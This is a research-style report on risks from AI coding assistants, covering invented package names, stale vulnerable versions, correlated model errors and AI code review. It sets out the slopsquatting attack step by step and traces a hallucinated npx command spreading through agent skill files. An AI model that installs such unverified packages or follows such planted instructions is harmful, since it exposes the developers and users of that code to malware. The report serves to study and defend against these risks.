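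The security company Rapid7 reports a much shorter interval. The median time from a vulnerability's publication to its addition to the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to five in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. VulnCheck's list covers a different set of vulnerabilities, so the two medians are not comparable, though both fell.

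AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities has not yet led to a matching rise in attacks. Of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. Many of the 1,061 were recent, however, and exploitation often comes months or years after publication.

### Do AI-made flaws surface sooner?

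It remains unclear whether people find AI-made flaws sooner or later than human-made ones. Wang and colleagues report how often AI introduces and repairs vulnerabilities, but they give no times.

Comparing the ages of known flaws would make AI-made flaws look short-lived even if they took as long to find as human-made ones. Most of the signed AI code in the most-depended-on packages is less than about a year old, so people have found any known flaw in that code quickly, whereas human-made flaws found today may be ten years old.

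Comparing only code written in the same months would remove this bias. But if AI code had twice as many known flaws after a year, it might contain more flaws, or people might be finding them sooner. To separate the two effects, researchers could scan both sets of code thoroughly with the same tools and check how many of the flaws had already been found without the scan.

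## Do coding assistants lead many projects to the same bad packages?

Coding assistants do lead many projects to the same bad packages, at least when they don't look packages up. Models from different companies make up many of the same package names and tend to choose the same older versions. Agents that look up a package before adding it seem to make fewer of these mistakes. There is weaker evidence that assistants steer everyone towards the same few packages.

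Suppose the travel agency, the school and the bank each ask an assistant how to read dates, and it tells all three to install version 1.4.3 of B. Although the assistant gave its advice three times, all three programs got the slow pattern from B, so a single new release of B can fix all three.

### Packages that do not exist

Models sometimes recommend a package that does not exist but has a plausible name, which researchers call a package hallucination. At first the mistake is mostly harmless, because the installation fails. But anyone can claim an unused name on npm or PyPI, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. An attack, known as slopsquatting, goes like this:

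1. The attacker puts many programming questions to one or more models and collects the invented names.
2. The attacker publishes malicious packages under those names.
3. A programmer asks a model a similar question, and it recommends one of the names.
4. The package manager finds the package, now that it exists, and installs it.

The attacker never has to contact the victim. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, estimates that collecting package names on a large scale costs about $1,160.

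In April 2026 Churilov put some 40,000 programming questions to each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and collected 199,840 answers. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist at the time, and 2.2–3.4% of answers included at least one invented package. In the 2024 study that Churilov repeated, invented packages averaged 5.2% of mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. DeepSeek, the only open model in the new test, had a rate similar to the others, but the lowest rate for any model was almost unchanged, at 3.59% in the 2024 study and 3.63% in the new one.

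All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These make up less than 5% of the study's 2,282 invented names but 42% of the mentions of invented packages. An attacker who registered them could reach users of all five models. However, not all of the names are available. Four of the npm names begin with a prefix that belongs to an existing organisation, and PyPI's security team found that, under its rules, only 41 names on an earlier, longer list were available to register.

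The models also repeat the package names they invent. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026) cites an older test in which researchers asked the same questions ten times, and 43% of the invented names appeared every time.

Churilov suggests that the models learned some of these names from the same tutorials. In Python, a package's install name can differ from the name used to import it, so people install opencv-python but write "import cv2". If a tutorial mixed up the two names, every model trained on it could learn the same wrong name. This explanation is plausible, but Churilov did not test it.

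Researchers can make the same mistake. Churilov first reported 127 shared names, then found that 26 of them came from correct import lines. Raj and Sahu (2026) report in *Names Can Hurt* that half of the suspicious names in their tests already existed on PyPI as lookalikes of real projects. But at least 54 of those 90 warnings concerned names such as faiss and skimage, which correct code uses to import the real packages. Many of the warnings may therefore have been false alarms, and nobody has shown that the lookalikes are malicious.

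Switching to another company's model offers little protection against the shared names. In Churilov's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared about 18% of their combined invented names, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies, shared 34%. Raj and Sahu recommend a backup from another model family because a larger Llama model failed on 84% of the questions that a smaller one had failed, but they did not test a backup from another family. The questions passed to the larger Llama model were the hardest, and many were written to provoke invented names, so a model from another family might have failed on most of them too.

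### Does anyone register the names?

On 29 April 2026 Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI and the security company Socket. The next day Churilov accidentally published it in a public code repository, where it stayed until 7 November. The mistake worked somewhat like a controlled test, because if attackers watch for such lists, they should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones.

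People did not register the published names at a higher rate than the unpublished ones. Within about six months, they had registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each. Churilov chose the main comparison before checking the registries, limiting the unpublished names to those that exactly four of the five models had invented. In that comparison, people had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones.

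This rules out a rush to register the names, but not a modest effect, because the experiment could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if it reached about 10%. The list may also have reached few attackers, since an archived copy was downloaded only 20 times.

Of the 25 packages that people registered, one carried malware and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, and researchers may have registered some of them to keep attackers from using the names. The models also recommended at least 23 names once used by malware that the registries had since removed.

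The danger per answer is therefore currently small. If the registered names come up as often as the others, the chance that an answer includes one is roughly 3% × 1%, or three in 10,000, and many of those packages may be harmless. But an attacker would choose the names that come up most often, so this average would understate the danger.

Churilov's models answered without access to a package registry. An agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist gets an error and can look for a real one. Once somebody has registered the name, the package installs without an error.

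### The react-codeshift case

An invented package name can also spread by copying. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced one through skill files, which are written instructions for how a coding agent should do a certain kind of task. On 17 October 2025, a programmer added 47 AI-written skills to a public repository. At least two included instructions to run a tool called react-codeshift. No such package existed. A model had apparently merged the names of two real npm packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

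Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name on 14 January 2026 to keep it from attackers. By then, 89 days after the original commit, 237 repositories contained the instruction. The empty package had about 74 downloads on its first day and 12 over the next five days.

All 237 repositories trace back to the same commit. About 100 are direct copies with the file still in its original place, and one user copied it into more than 30 repositories. Someone also translated the file into Japanese. The case shows one model's mistake spreading through copied files rather than many models making the same mistake. None of the repositories was a major project.

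Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the instructions, because downloads of an unused package normally fall to zero after automatic scanners have checked it. That inference is reasonable, but download counts do not show who or what made the requests. Even if every download came from an agent, one to four a day is very few for 237 repositories, so the number of copies greatly overstates how often anyone used them.

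An attacker who had registered the name first could still have seriously harmed those few users. npm's new block on install scripts would not have protected them, because the instruction used npx, which runs the package itself.

### Vulnerable versions

Assistants also recommend real packages in versions with known vulnerabilities. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests to 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. They checked whether each version a pull request introduced had a vulnerability that was already public at the time. The last row of the table below is calculated from their totals.

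| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Choices with a known vulnerability | 924 | 659 |
| Share of packages added or updated | 2.46% | 1.64% |
| Vulnerable choices per 100 pull requests | 2.8 | 10.0 |

Agents look about 50% worse than people when measured per package, but people look more than three times as bad as agents when measured per pull request. Neither comparison is fair, because the two groups were doing different work. The average human pull request changed nearly ten dependencies, while the average agent pull request changed fewer than two. Some people were probably upgrading many packages at once to get newer versions. That would also help explain why people removed 1,975 vulnerable dependencies and agents only 826. Singla and colleagues say they could not match the two groups' tasks, and they offer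 the human figures only as context.

When agents chose a vulnerable package version, a safe version already existed 87% of the time. Switching to a safe version required moving to a new major version in 37% of cases for agents, compared with 13% for people. This suggests that agents often choose from old release lines, which may be because they recall versions from their training data, but a different mix of projects could also explain the difference.

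The underlying counts are also uncertain. Singla and colleagues' figures imply that agents added about 24,000 dependencies. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) searched 26,760 agent pull requests from the same collection and found only 2,128. It covered four programming language groups rather than seven registries, but that seems unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference. It found new dependencies in only nine of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, which looks too low. Until someone reconciles the two counts, the 2.46% is best treated as rough.

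### The same old versions

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different models choose the same package versions. The researchers gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from the website Stack Overflow and asked for a version number beside each package. For the package `requests`, which fetches data from the web, three quarters of the answers gave version 2.31.0, although more than 50 versions exist. For `djangorestframework`, used to build web services, 73% gave 3.14.0, and for the mathematics package `numpy`, 43% gave 1.24.3.

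The typical version the models chose came out between 9 and 31 months before the end of a model's training data. Older versions have had more time to appear in tutorials and other people's projects, so they show up more often in the training data. Most of the vulnerabilities in the chosen versions were already public when training ended. Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions made almost no difference.

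According to the study, 37–56% of the answers included a package version with a known vulnerability. This range overstates the models' contribution for two reasons. The researchers selected only questions about packages with at least one recorded vulnerability. And when a model gave no version, they filled in the newest release as of February 2026, which sometimes had a vulnerability.

GPT-5.4's results show how much the second problem matters. When asked to write a version beside each package, the model did so for 95% of them, and 46% of its answers counted as vulnerable. When asked for a separate requirements file, it gave a version for only 6% of packages. The researchers filled in nearly all the missing versions, and 28% of the answers still counted as vulnerable. The model's own choices therefore seem to account for about 18 of the 46 percentage points.

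The study's most common vulnerable choice, version 6.0.1 of the web framework Django, also looks like one of these substitutes, because it appears in the results of all ten models, including some whose training data ended in 2024. The models' agreement on requests 2.31.0 and djangorestframework 3.14.0 is much better evidence that they tend to choose the same versions.

A version number in a comment has no effect until somebody acts on it. The requirements file is closer to normal practice, and the three leading commercial models left out at least 84% of the version numbers there. When only a package name is given, the installer normally fetches the newest release, which avoids old vulnerabilities but exposes the project to a newly published bad release.

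### Agents that look versions up

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested newer models as agents that could run package managers and search registries. They set 60 tasks that did not mention any package and ran each one three times. They called a version stale if the agent's version rule did not allow the latest release. The table shows the share of runs with a stale version, excluding runs in which the agent did not add the expected package.

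| Where the package came from | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 100% | 100% |
| Maven | 20% | 63% |
| Cargo | 12% | 8% |
| Go | 10% | 13% |
| npm | 0% | 0% |
| PyPI | 0% | 0% |
| All | 29% | 39% |

GitHub Actions are ready-made steps for automated builds. No package manager command adds them, so both agents typed versions from memory. For example, they wrote version 4 of a common step when version 7 was current. If GitHub Actions are excluded, the overall shares fall to 10% for Claude and 22% for DeepSeek.

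The difference on Maven also comes from checking the registry, which Claude did in 24 of its 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14. On PyPI, both agents mostly used a command that finds the newest release and writes it into the project. This probably explains why they had no stale Python versions, while the models that Wang, Wu and colleagues tested had so many. Sharma and colleagues also used newer models, so tools may not be the only reason.

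An outdated release may have no known flaws, and the agents sometimes chose one on purpose because the project needed it. The newest release can also be unsafe. During the three hours when the malicious axios release was on npm, an agent that always chose the latest version would probably have installed it.

### A few favourites

Even a well-chosen package can make many projects fail at once if they all use it. Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot already account for more than 80% of agent use, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026).

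*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that coding models overuse NumPy. It tested eight models, all now several generations old, on 525 Python tasks. The models used NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did without it. Each model used only 32–39 different packages, and all eight used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib most. That narrow range is weaker evidence of bias, because the reference solutions used only 34 packages.

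Twist and Zhang later found that agents imported 3,988 different outside packages in real pull requests. They see this as a sharp contrast with the earlier result, but an agent working on an existing project mostly uses the packages its developers have already chosen. The count may therefore reflect the variety of projects more than the agents' preferences.

New choices are a better test. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) gave Codex and Claude Code open questions, such as which search tool to use, in five small projects. Their most common choice was the same in seven of twelve categories, but in six of those it was to write custom code. The only product they agreed on was Grafana, a tool for viewing system logs.

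The published shares make it possible to estimate how often two projects would end up with the same tool. If one agent picks tool i with probability pᵢ and the other with probability qᵢ, the chance of a match is

match = Σ pᵢqᵢ.

The table applies this to the five categories in which the favourites differed, leaving out custom code.

| Category | Both use Claude Code | Both use Codex | One uses each |
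|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript tools | 44% | 32% | 16% |
| Text messages and notifications | 38% | 13% | 17% |
| Search | 18% | 13% | 12% |
| Running code on hosted servers | 14% | 25% | 8% |
| Scheduled tasks | 13% | 12% | 9% |

Two projects are usually less likely to share a tool if their programmers use different agents. The chance averages about 12% for a mixed pair, 19% for two Codex users and 25% for two Claude Code users. These figures exaggerate the benefit of using different agents, because Amplifying published full shares only for categories where the agents disagreed. Each estimate is also based on only 30 to 75 answers per agent, and some of the tools are online services, not packages.

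None of these studies compares coding agents with people choosing tools for the same new projects. Programmers also copy one another and prefer well-known packages, and npm projects already relied heavily on a few packages in 2018, years before coding agents. Agents may therefore add little to this concentration.

Newer models may reduce the sharing of packages by writing more of the code themselves. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* found that custom code rose from 11% of choices for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 21% for Claude Fable 5 on the same questions. For caching, which stores results temporarily so that a program doesn't have to compute them again, it rose from none to 57%. Amplifying sells this kind of research to companies whose tools the models might choose, and it tested only four small new projects. If the trend holds in ordinary use, fewer projects will inherit flaws from a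 shared caching package, but more will be exposed to any mistake the model repeats when it writes a cache.

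## Do different AI models make the same programming mistakes?

Different AI models make many of the same programming mistakes. When two AI-written programs for the same task are both partly wrong, they usually fail on the same inputs more often than expected by chance, even if they come from different models. The overlap is somewhat greater when both programs come from the same model. Human programmers also make the same mistakes as each other, and the main study of AI-written programs doesn't include human-written ones for comparison, so we can't yet tell whether AI makes the problem worse.

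Using a variety of models offers less protection if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the school and the bank used different assistants to write their date readers, and an attacker found a string that froze the school's server. The attacker would have good reason to try that string on the bank if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, but no particular reason if their mistakes are independent.

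### A test of independence

Two programs fail independently if knowing that one fails on an input tells you nothing about whether the other will. Suppose somebody runs both date readers on the same 30 dates, and the school's program fails on six of them and the bank's on five. The school's program fails on a fifth of all the dates, so by chance it should also fail on a fifth of the five that defeat the bank's program, which is one. In general, if two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, chance predicts this many shared failures:

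expected = F₁F₂ / T.

Now suppose they actually share four. Even for independent programs the number would vary around one, with a variance of

variance = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)).

The variance is 0.69, so the standard deviation is 0.83. Four shared failures is three more than expected, or about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. Independent programs with these failure counts would share four or more failures only about once in 390 cases.

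In N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s, separate teams write the same program and the system follows the majority answer, so that one team's mistake does no harm. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently, and found that they fail on the same inputs significantly more often than independent programs would. People had misread unclear specifications in the same way and chosen similar designs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the follow-up work, in which a few kinds of fault accounted for most of the shared failures. It also cites a later analysis by Les Hatton showing that running several versions can be worthwhile even when their failures aren't fully independent.

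### Twelve models and 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) applied the test above to AI-written programs. The researchers gave twelve models 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. Each model made five attempts at each combination, for a total of 900 programs per problem. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, such as the largest input allowed.

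The researchers discarded about 41% of the programs because they failed three basic checks. Another 40% passed every test. The comparison of failures therefore covers only the remaining 19%, which partly solved their problem. Among these, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts on the ordinary tests, and 71.8% did so on the edge cases.

Pairs of programs failed the same tests more often than chance would predict, by an average of 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Their failures were only a little more alike on edge cases. These scores differ more because they also rise with the number of tests, and there were ten ordinary tests and 21 edge cases. Each score equals r√(T − 1), where r is the correlation between the two programs' failures and T is the number of tests, so the averages correspond to correlations of roughly 0.7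 on ordinary tests and 0.8 on edge cases.

The choice of model made the most difference. Two programs from the same model scored 0.36 higher on average than two from different models on ordinary tests, and 0.78 higher on edge cases. Changing the programming language helped a little, but changing the prompt style made almost no difference, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution.

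Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems. In one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of relying on totals such as the size of the grid and ignoring where the values were. Test results can therefore understate how often programs share a mistake. In another problem, many programs worked through a long series of steps instead of calculating the answer directly, and ran out of time on large inputs. This resembles the slow pattern in B, which also handles ordinary input correctly.

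### What voting gains

The researchers then let groups of programs vote on each answer. The table shows how often the result was fully correct. It also shows the gain from voting as a share of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

| Programs voting | Reliability | Share of possible gain, all groups | Groups from one model | Groups from several models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
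| 1 | 0.88 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.90 | 43% | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 44% | 24% | 44% |

If the programs had failed independently, voting among five of them would have raised reliability from 0.88 to roughly 0.95. The starting figure of 0.88 is odd, since only 68% of the programs that survived the basic checks passed every test. It may leave out the edge cases or weight the problems differently. Either way, voting achieved less than half the improvement expected from independent failures.

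Mixing models was also no more reliable than using one good model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97 when their programs voted together, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

### How far the result carries over

The test assumes that all the inputs are equally difficult, and they rarely are. Suppose five of the 30 dates are hard, and each program has an 80% chance of failing on each of those but only a 4% chance on each of the rest. Each program will fail on about five dates, so the formula predicts 0.8 shared failures. The programs will actually share about 3.2, even if the two models learned nothing from the same source. Nogueira and colleagues reduce this problem by analysing edge cases separately, but ordinary tests also vary in difficulty.

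The reason for the overlap hardly matters when estimating how many systems will fail at once, but it is very important when deciding whether reliance on AI is to blame, because human programmers would also fail on the hard dates. Knight and Leveson's result is a reason not to assume that overlap between AI programs is caused by AI.

The researchers also left out 824 problems that were too hard and 342 that were too easy, because independence is hard to measure when all the programs fail or all succeed. They argue that contest problems are a best case for independence, since their precise instructions leave little to misread. That is reasonable, but real projects also differ from one another in ways that contest entries don't, which could lead the same model to make different mistakes in each. All twelve models were well behind today's best, which would solve many of these problems.

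### Do mistakes grow more alike as models improve?

In Nogueira and colleagues' data, stronger models made less similar mistakes. The least similar pair was GPT-OSS, which solved the most problems, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with an average similarity score of 0.80. Two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scored 2.40. Two large studies of multiple-choice questions found the opposite trend.

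*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They did so 60% of the time on one public leaderboard with 71 models, compared with 33% expected by chance, and 42% of the time on another with 349 models, compared with 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. On the first leaderboard, agreement would be about 13 percentage points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only two points higher if they came from the same company. On the second, it would be five points higher for the same difference in accuracy and nearly seven points higher for models from the same company.

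Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models in its own band from other developers. They used a measure that subtracts the agreement one would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

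Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

The findings probably conflict partly because the studies count shared mistakes differently. In a multiple-choice test, two models make the same mistake if they pick the same wrong option. A weak model may choose among three wrong options almost at random, while stronger models may rule out two and all choose the third. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct and may attract better models. In the programming tests, the researchers recorded only that a program failed, not which wrong answer it gave, so they couldn't detect this pattern. They had also discarded programs that failed basic checks, which were probably the closest equivalent to random guesses by weak models.

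The studies also compare different pairs of models. Goel and colleagues compare strong models with each other. A model may stand out in Nogueira and colleagues' study mainly because most of the others are weaker and make simple mistakes that it avoids. On one problem, for example, four models produced 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time, and the strongest models produced none.

The programming study's score can also make a strong and a weak model look more different than they are. On ten tests, two programs that fail the same five score 3. If one fails five and the other fails one of those five, they score 1, even though the better program fails no test that the other passes. Programs from stronger models probably fail fewer tests, which would lower their scores against weaker models. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash also gained more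 from voting together than any other pair.

Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models and on which models and questions one compares. If so, there may be no single answer to whether models are growing more alike. The programming study is more directly relevant to code, but it covers only twelve models and none of the current leaders.

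Models may fail together less often even if their mistakes become more alike. Suppose two models each get 10% of tasks wrong, and when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 40% of the time. Both then fail on 4% of tasks. If better models each get 2% wrong and the overlap rises to 60%, both fail on only 1.2%. But the second model now gets right only 40% of the tasks the first gets wrong, down from 60%.

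### Learning from the same flawed code

Most coding models learn from much the same public code, which contains bugs. Gao and colleagues list the quality and diversity of training data among the main influences on bugs in AI-written code. Churilov gave a similar explanation for the package names that all five models invented.

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reproduce specific old bugs. They gave seven older models the code leading up to each of 546 known bugs from open-source Java projects and asked them to continue it. They then compared the first line each model wrote with the original bug and its later correction. Of the 1,043 lines that looked more like the bug than the correction, 415 (about 40%) copied the bug exactly. That share ranged from 15% for Gemma 7B to 83% for GPT-4o. The paper's abstract gives the overall share as 44.44%,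 which does not match its own counts.

GPT-4o very likely memorized some of these bugs. It reproduced the old bug exactly 152 times and the correction exactly 151 times, together 55% of cases, but it matched the original on only 34% of comparable lines with no known bug. The bugs come from Defects4J, a widely used research collection, so both versions could easily have been in the model's training data. Few ordinary bugs are as well known. The other six models produced exact matches less often on buggy lines than on ordinary ones. They may have reproduced some bugs just because they were the most natural code to write next, as they had been for the original programmer.

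### A fifteen-year-old mistake

*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) traces one insecure piece of code from its early appearances online to the answers of AI chatbots. The code is a short JavaScript program that sends visitors files from a public folder. It finds each file by joining the folder's location to whatever path the visitor requests. An attacker can repeat "../" in the request to get out of the folder and read private files elsewhere on the server.

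The oldest copy the researchers found dates from 2010. A programmer left a comment pointing out the flaw in 2012. Others raised it again in 2014 and 2018, and both times somebody replied that the code was safe. People who tested the attack often used a web browser, which removes the "../" before sending the request, so the attack seemed to fail. The code spread to Stack Overflow, to documentation on Mozilla's site and to several programming courses. An automated search of GitHub found 1,756 projects where the attack worked.

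The researchers then asked eight chatbots, ten times each, to write such a program without outside packages. Of the 80 answers, 76 were insecure. When they asked the chatbots to make their code secure, 42 answers were still insecure. When they asked for a secure program from the start, 56 of 80 were insecure. The chatbots are now old, and at least three of the eight were settings of one product, Copilot, so this is weaker evidence of agreement between models than the total suggests.

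Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the chatbots learned the flaw from public code. This is likely, but they could not examine the training data. The ban on outside packages also pushed the chatbots towards the obvious way of writing the program, which is insecure. The history shows that people can repeat a flaw across hundreds of unconnected projects without AI.

A flaw is hard to remove when no single release can repair it. The researchers used GPT-4 to write fixes for most of the 1,756 projects, but only 63 projects, about 14% of those they had notified, had adopted a fix when the study appeared.

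### Copying from the project itself

Current coding agents also pick up flaws from the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 tasks in which agents had to rewrite a section of code that had been removed from a real C or C++ project. Each task had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure and one where it was mostly insecure.

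All five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, produced secure results less often beside insecure code than beside secure code, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. These tasks have no neutral version, so the gap combines the harm from insecure examples with the benefit of secure ones.

A second experiment separated the two. Three of the models wrote 96 small web applications, either alone or in a folder with other applications that they did not need for the task. Insecure applications in the folder lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The effect was much smaller than in the C and C++ projects, where the agents had to read the surrounding code to do their work. In those projects, warning the agents not to copy bugs reduced the effect but did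 not remove it.

This kind of copying could make different models' mistakes either more or less alike. Two agents will read the same bad examples if they work on the same project or on projects that began from the same template. On unrelated projects, even the same model may make different mistakes because it reads different code. The contest problems in Nogueira and colleagues' study had no surrounding code, so their results don't reflect this influence.

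### Can AI reviewers catch what AI authors miss?

When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own insecure code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead to explain the code, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another part of the project. Lack of knowledge was therefore often not the cause of the flaw, and a separate review could help catch it. But the researchers showed the agents only flawed code, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents would report flaws in sound code.

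An AI model is less useful for reviewing code if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers to exam-style questions without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate.

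*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI code review. One agent wrote a program, and four others reviewed its security, correctness, efficiency and readability and scored how ready it was for use. The first agent then revised the program, and the cycle ran for five rounds. The researchers repeated this with nine models on 280 tasks designed to invite security flaws, and checked the results with CodeQL.

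Review cut the overall rate of vulnerabilities by up to half. But in the programs the reviewers approved, some types of vulnerability became more common from round to round, and several of these were the same for different models. One lets an attacker redirect a website's visitors to another address, and another lets an attacker insert false entries in a program's log. The reviewers' scores also moved closer together and changed less in later rounds, so the reviewers became less likely to reverse an early mistake.

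Review can therefore reduce the number of flaws while making the remaining ones more alike. Suppose some code contains 100 flaws, 50 of one common type and 50 of many other types. If reviewers catch 10 of the common flaws and 40 of the others, they halve the total, but 80% of the remaining flaws are the common type. An attacker who knows how to exploit that type can try the same attack on many systems.

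Some of the apparent blind spots may have other explanations. If reviewers approve more programs in later rounds, a flaw can appear more often among approved programs without becoming harder to spot. CodeQL also makes mistakes, and when it flags harmless code, a reviewer that correctly approves the code will appear to have missed a flaw. The recurrence of the same types of flaw across different models is harder to dismiss, though a consistent error in CodeQL could contribute to that too.

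Ganesh and colleagues had one model write code and another review it, trying all six pairings of Qwen3-Coder-Next, Kimi K2.7 Code and Nemotron 3 Super. Certain vulnerabilities still became more common in approved code, which they attribute to blind spots that model families share. However, all four reviewers in each pairing used the same model, so the study did not test a panel in which every reviewer used a different one.

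## Is software becoming more alike as developers share the same assistants?

Programs are becoming more alike in their wording, but it is unclear whether more of them share the same flaws. The best evidence comes from data-science contests, where competitors increasingly write the same routine code but still choose different methods. Faults at a single AI company have also worsened answers for many users at once, though the published accounts don't link any flawed software to those faults.

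### The monoculture argument

Farmers who plant only one crop can lose everything to one disease. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that computers ran the same risk because nearly all used Microsoft Windows, which had 94% of the US consumer market in 2002. They thought the worms Nimda and Slammer spread so fast because the computers they attacked were so alike.

Geer and colleagues distinguish having spares from having variety. A hospital with a spare server can survive a random breakdown. But if both servers run the same system, an attack that disables one can disable the other, so the hospital also needs a different kind of system. In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, Geer credits the farming term "monoculture" to the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest, who was probably the first to apply it to computing, in 1997.

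One objection was that attackers go after whatever is popular. Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes the analyst Gartenberg, who pointed out that Macintosh users regularly had virus trouble when Apple held more than a tenth of the market. Variety would not stop attacks, but an attack on a system with a tenth of the market can reach at most a tenth of the computers.

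The argument only partly fits coding assistants. Every Windows computer had the same code, so one attack could work on all of them and one update from Microsoft could repair them all. When an assistant repeats a flaw across many programs, each program needs its own fix, but the flaws are rarely identical, so an attacker may have to adapt the attack to each program.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without an attack or other shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the top remaining applicant on its list.

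Here is an invented example with three applicants, only one of them suitable:

| Who ranks the applicants | Suitable one ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own recruiter | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| The shared algorithm | 60% | 20% | 20% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two applicants, who include the suitable one 80% of the time. If they use separate recruiters, the firm that chooses first hires the suitable applicant half the time. When it doesn't, the other firm does 62.5% of the time, because its recruiter ranks that applicant first in 50% of cases and second, behind the person the first firm hired, in 12.5%. One of the firms therefore hires the suitable applicant 81.25% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625), slightly more often than if both use the algorithm, even though the algorithm is better than either recruiter. But each firm improves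 its own chances by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both use it.

This result depends on two firms wanting to hire the same person. It does not carry over to writing code, because two clinics can use the same good code for reading dates without depriving each other of anything. It is more relevant to reviewing code, where a second review is useful only if it can catch what the first one missed. Even in hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

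### How concentrated is the use of assistants?

Coding assistants are much less concentrated than operating systems were in 2003. There are dozens of coding agents, but Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot account for more than 80% of use. If sᵢ is the share of use that goes to agent i, the chance that two randomly chosen users have the same one is

chance of a match = Σ sᵢ².

If the four leading coding agents each had 20% of developers and many small agents split the rest, the chance that two randomly chosen developers used the same agent would be about 16%. If one leader had 50% and the other three had 10% each, the chance would be about 28%. In 2002, the chance that two randomly chosen consumer computers both ran Windows was at least 88%.

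Codex leads in pull requests and Claude Code in commits, so the ranking depends on which is counted. These shares cover only agent use, and people still write or heavily edit a great deal of code.

The tool a developer uses only roughly indicates which model wrote the code. Copilot, for example, offers models from several companies, so a Copilot user and a Claude Code user may be getting code from the same model. Different models also make many of the same mistakes, as the contest-problem experiments showed. The shares of individual tools therefore understate how similar their output could be.

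### Was software already this uniform?

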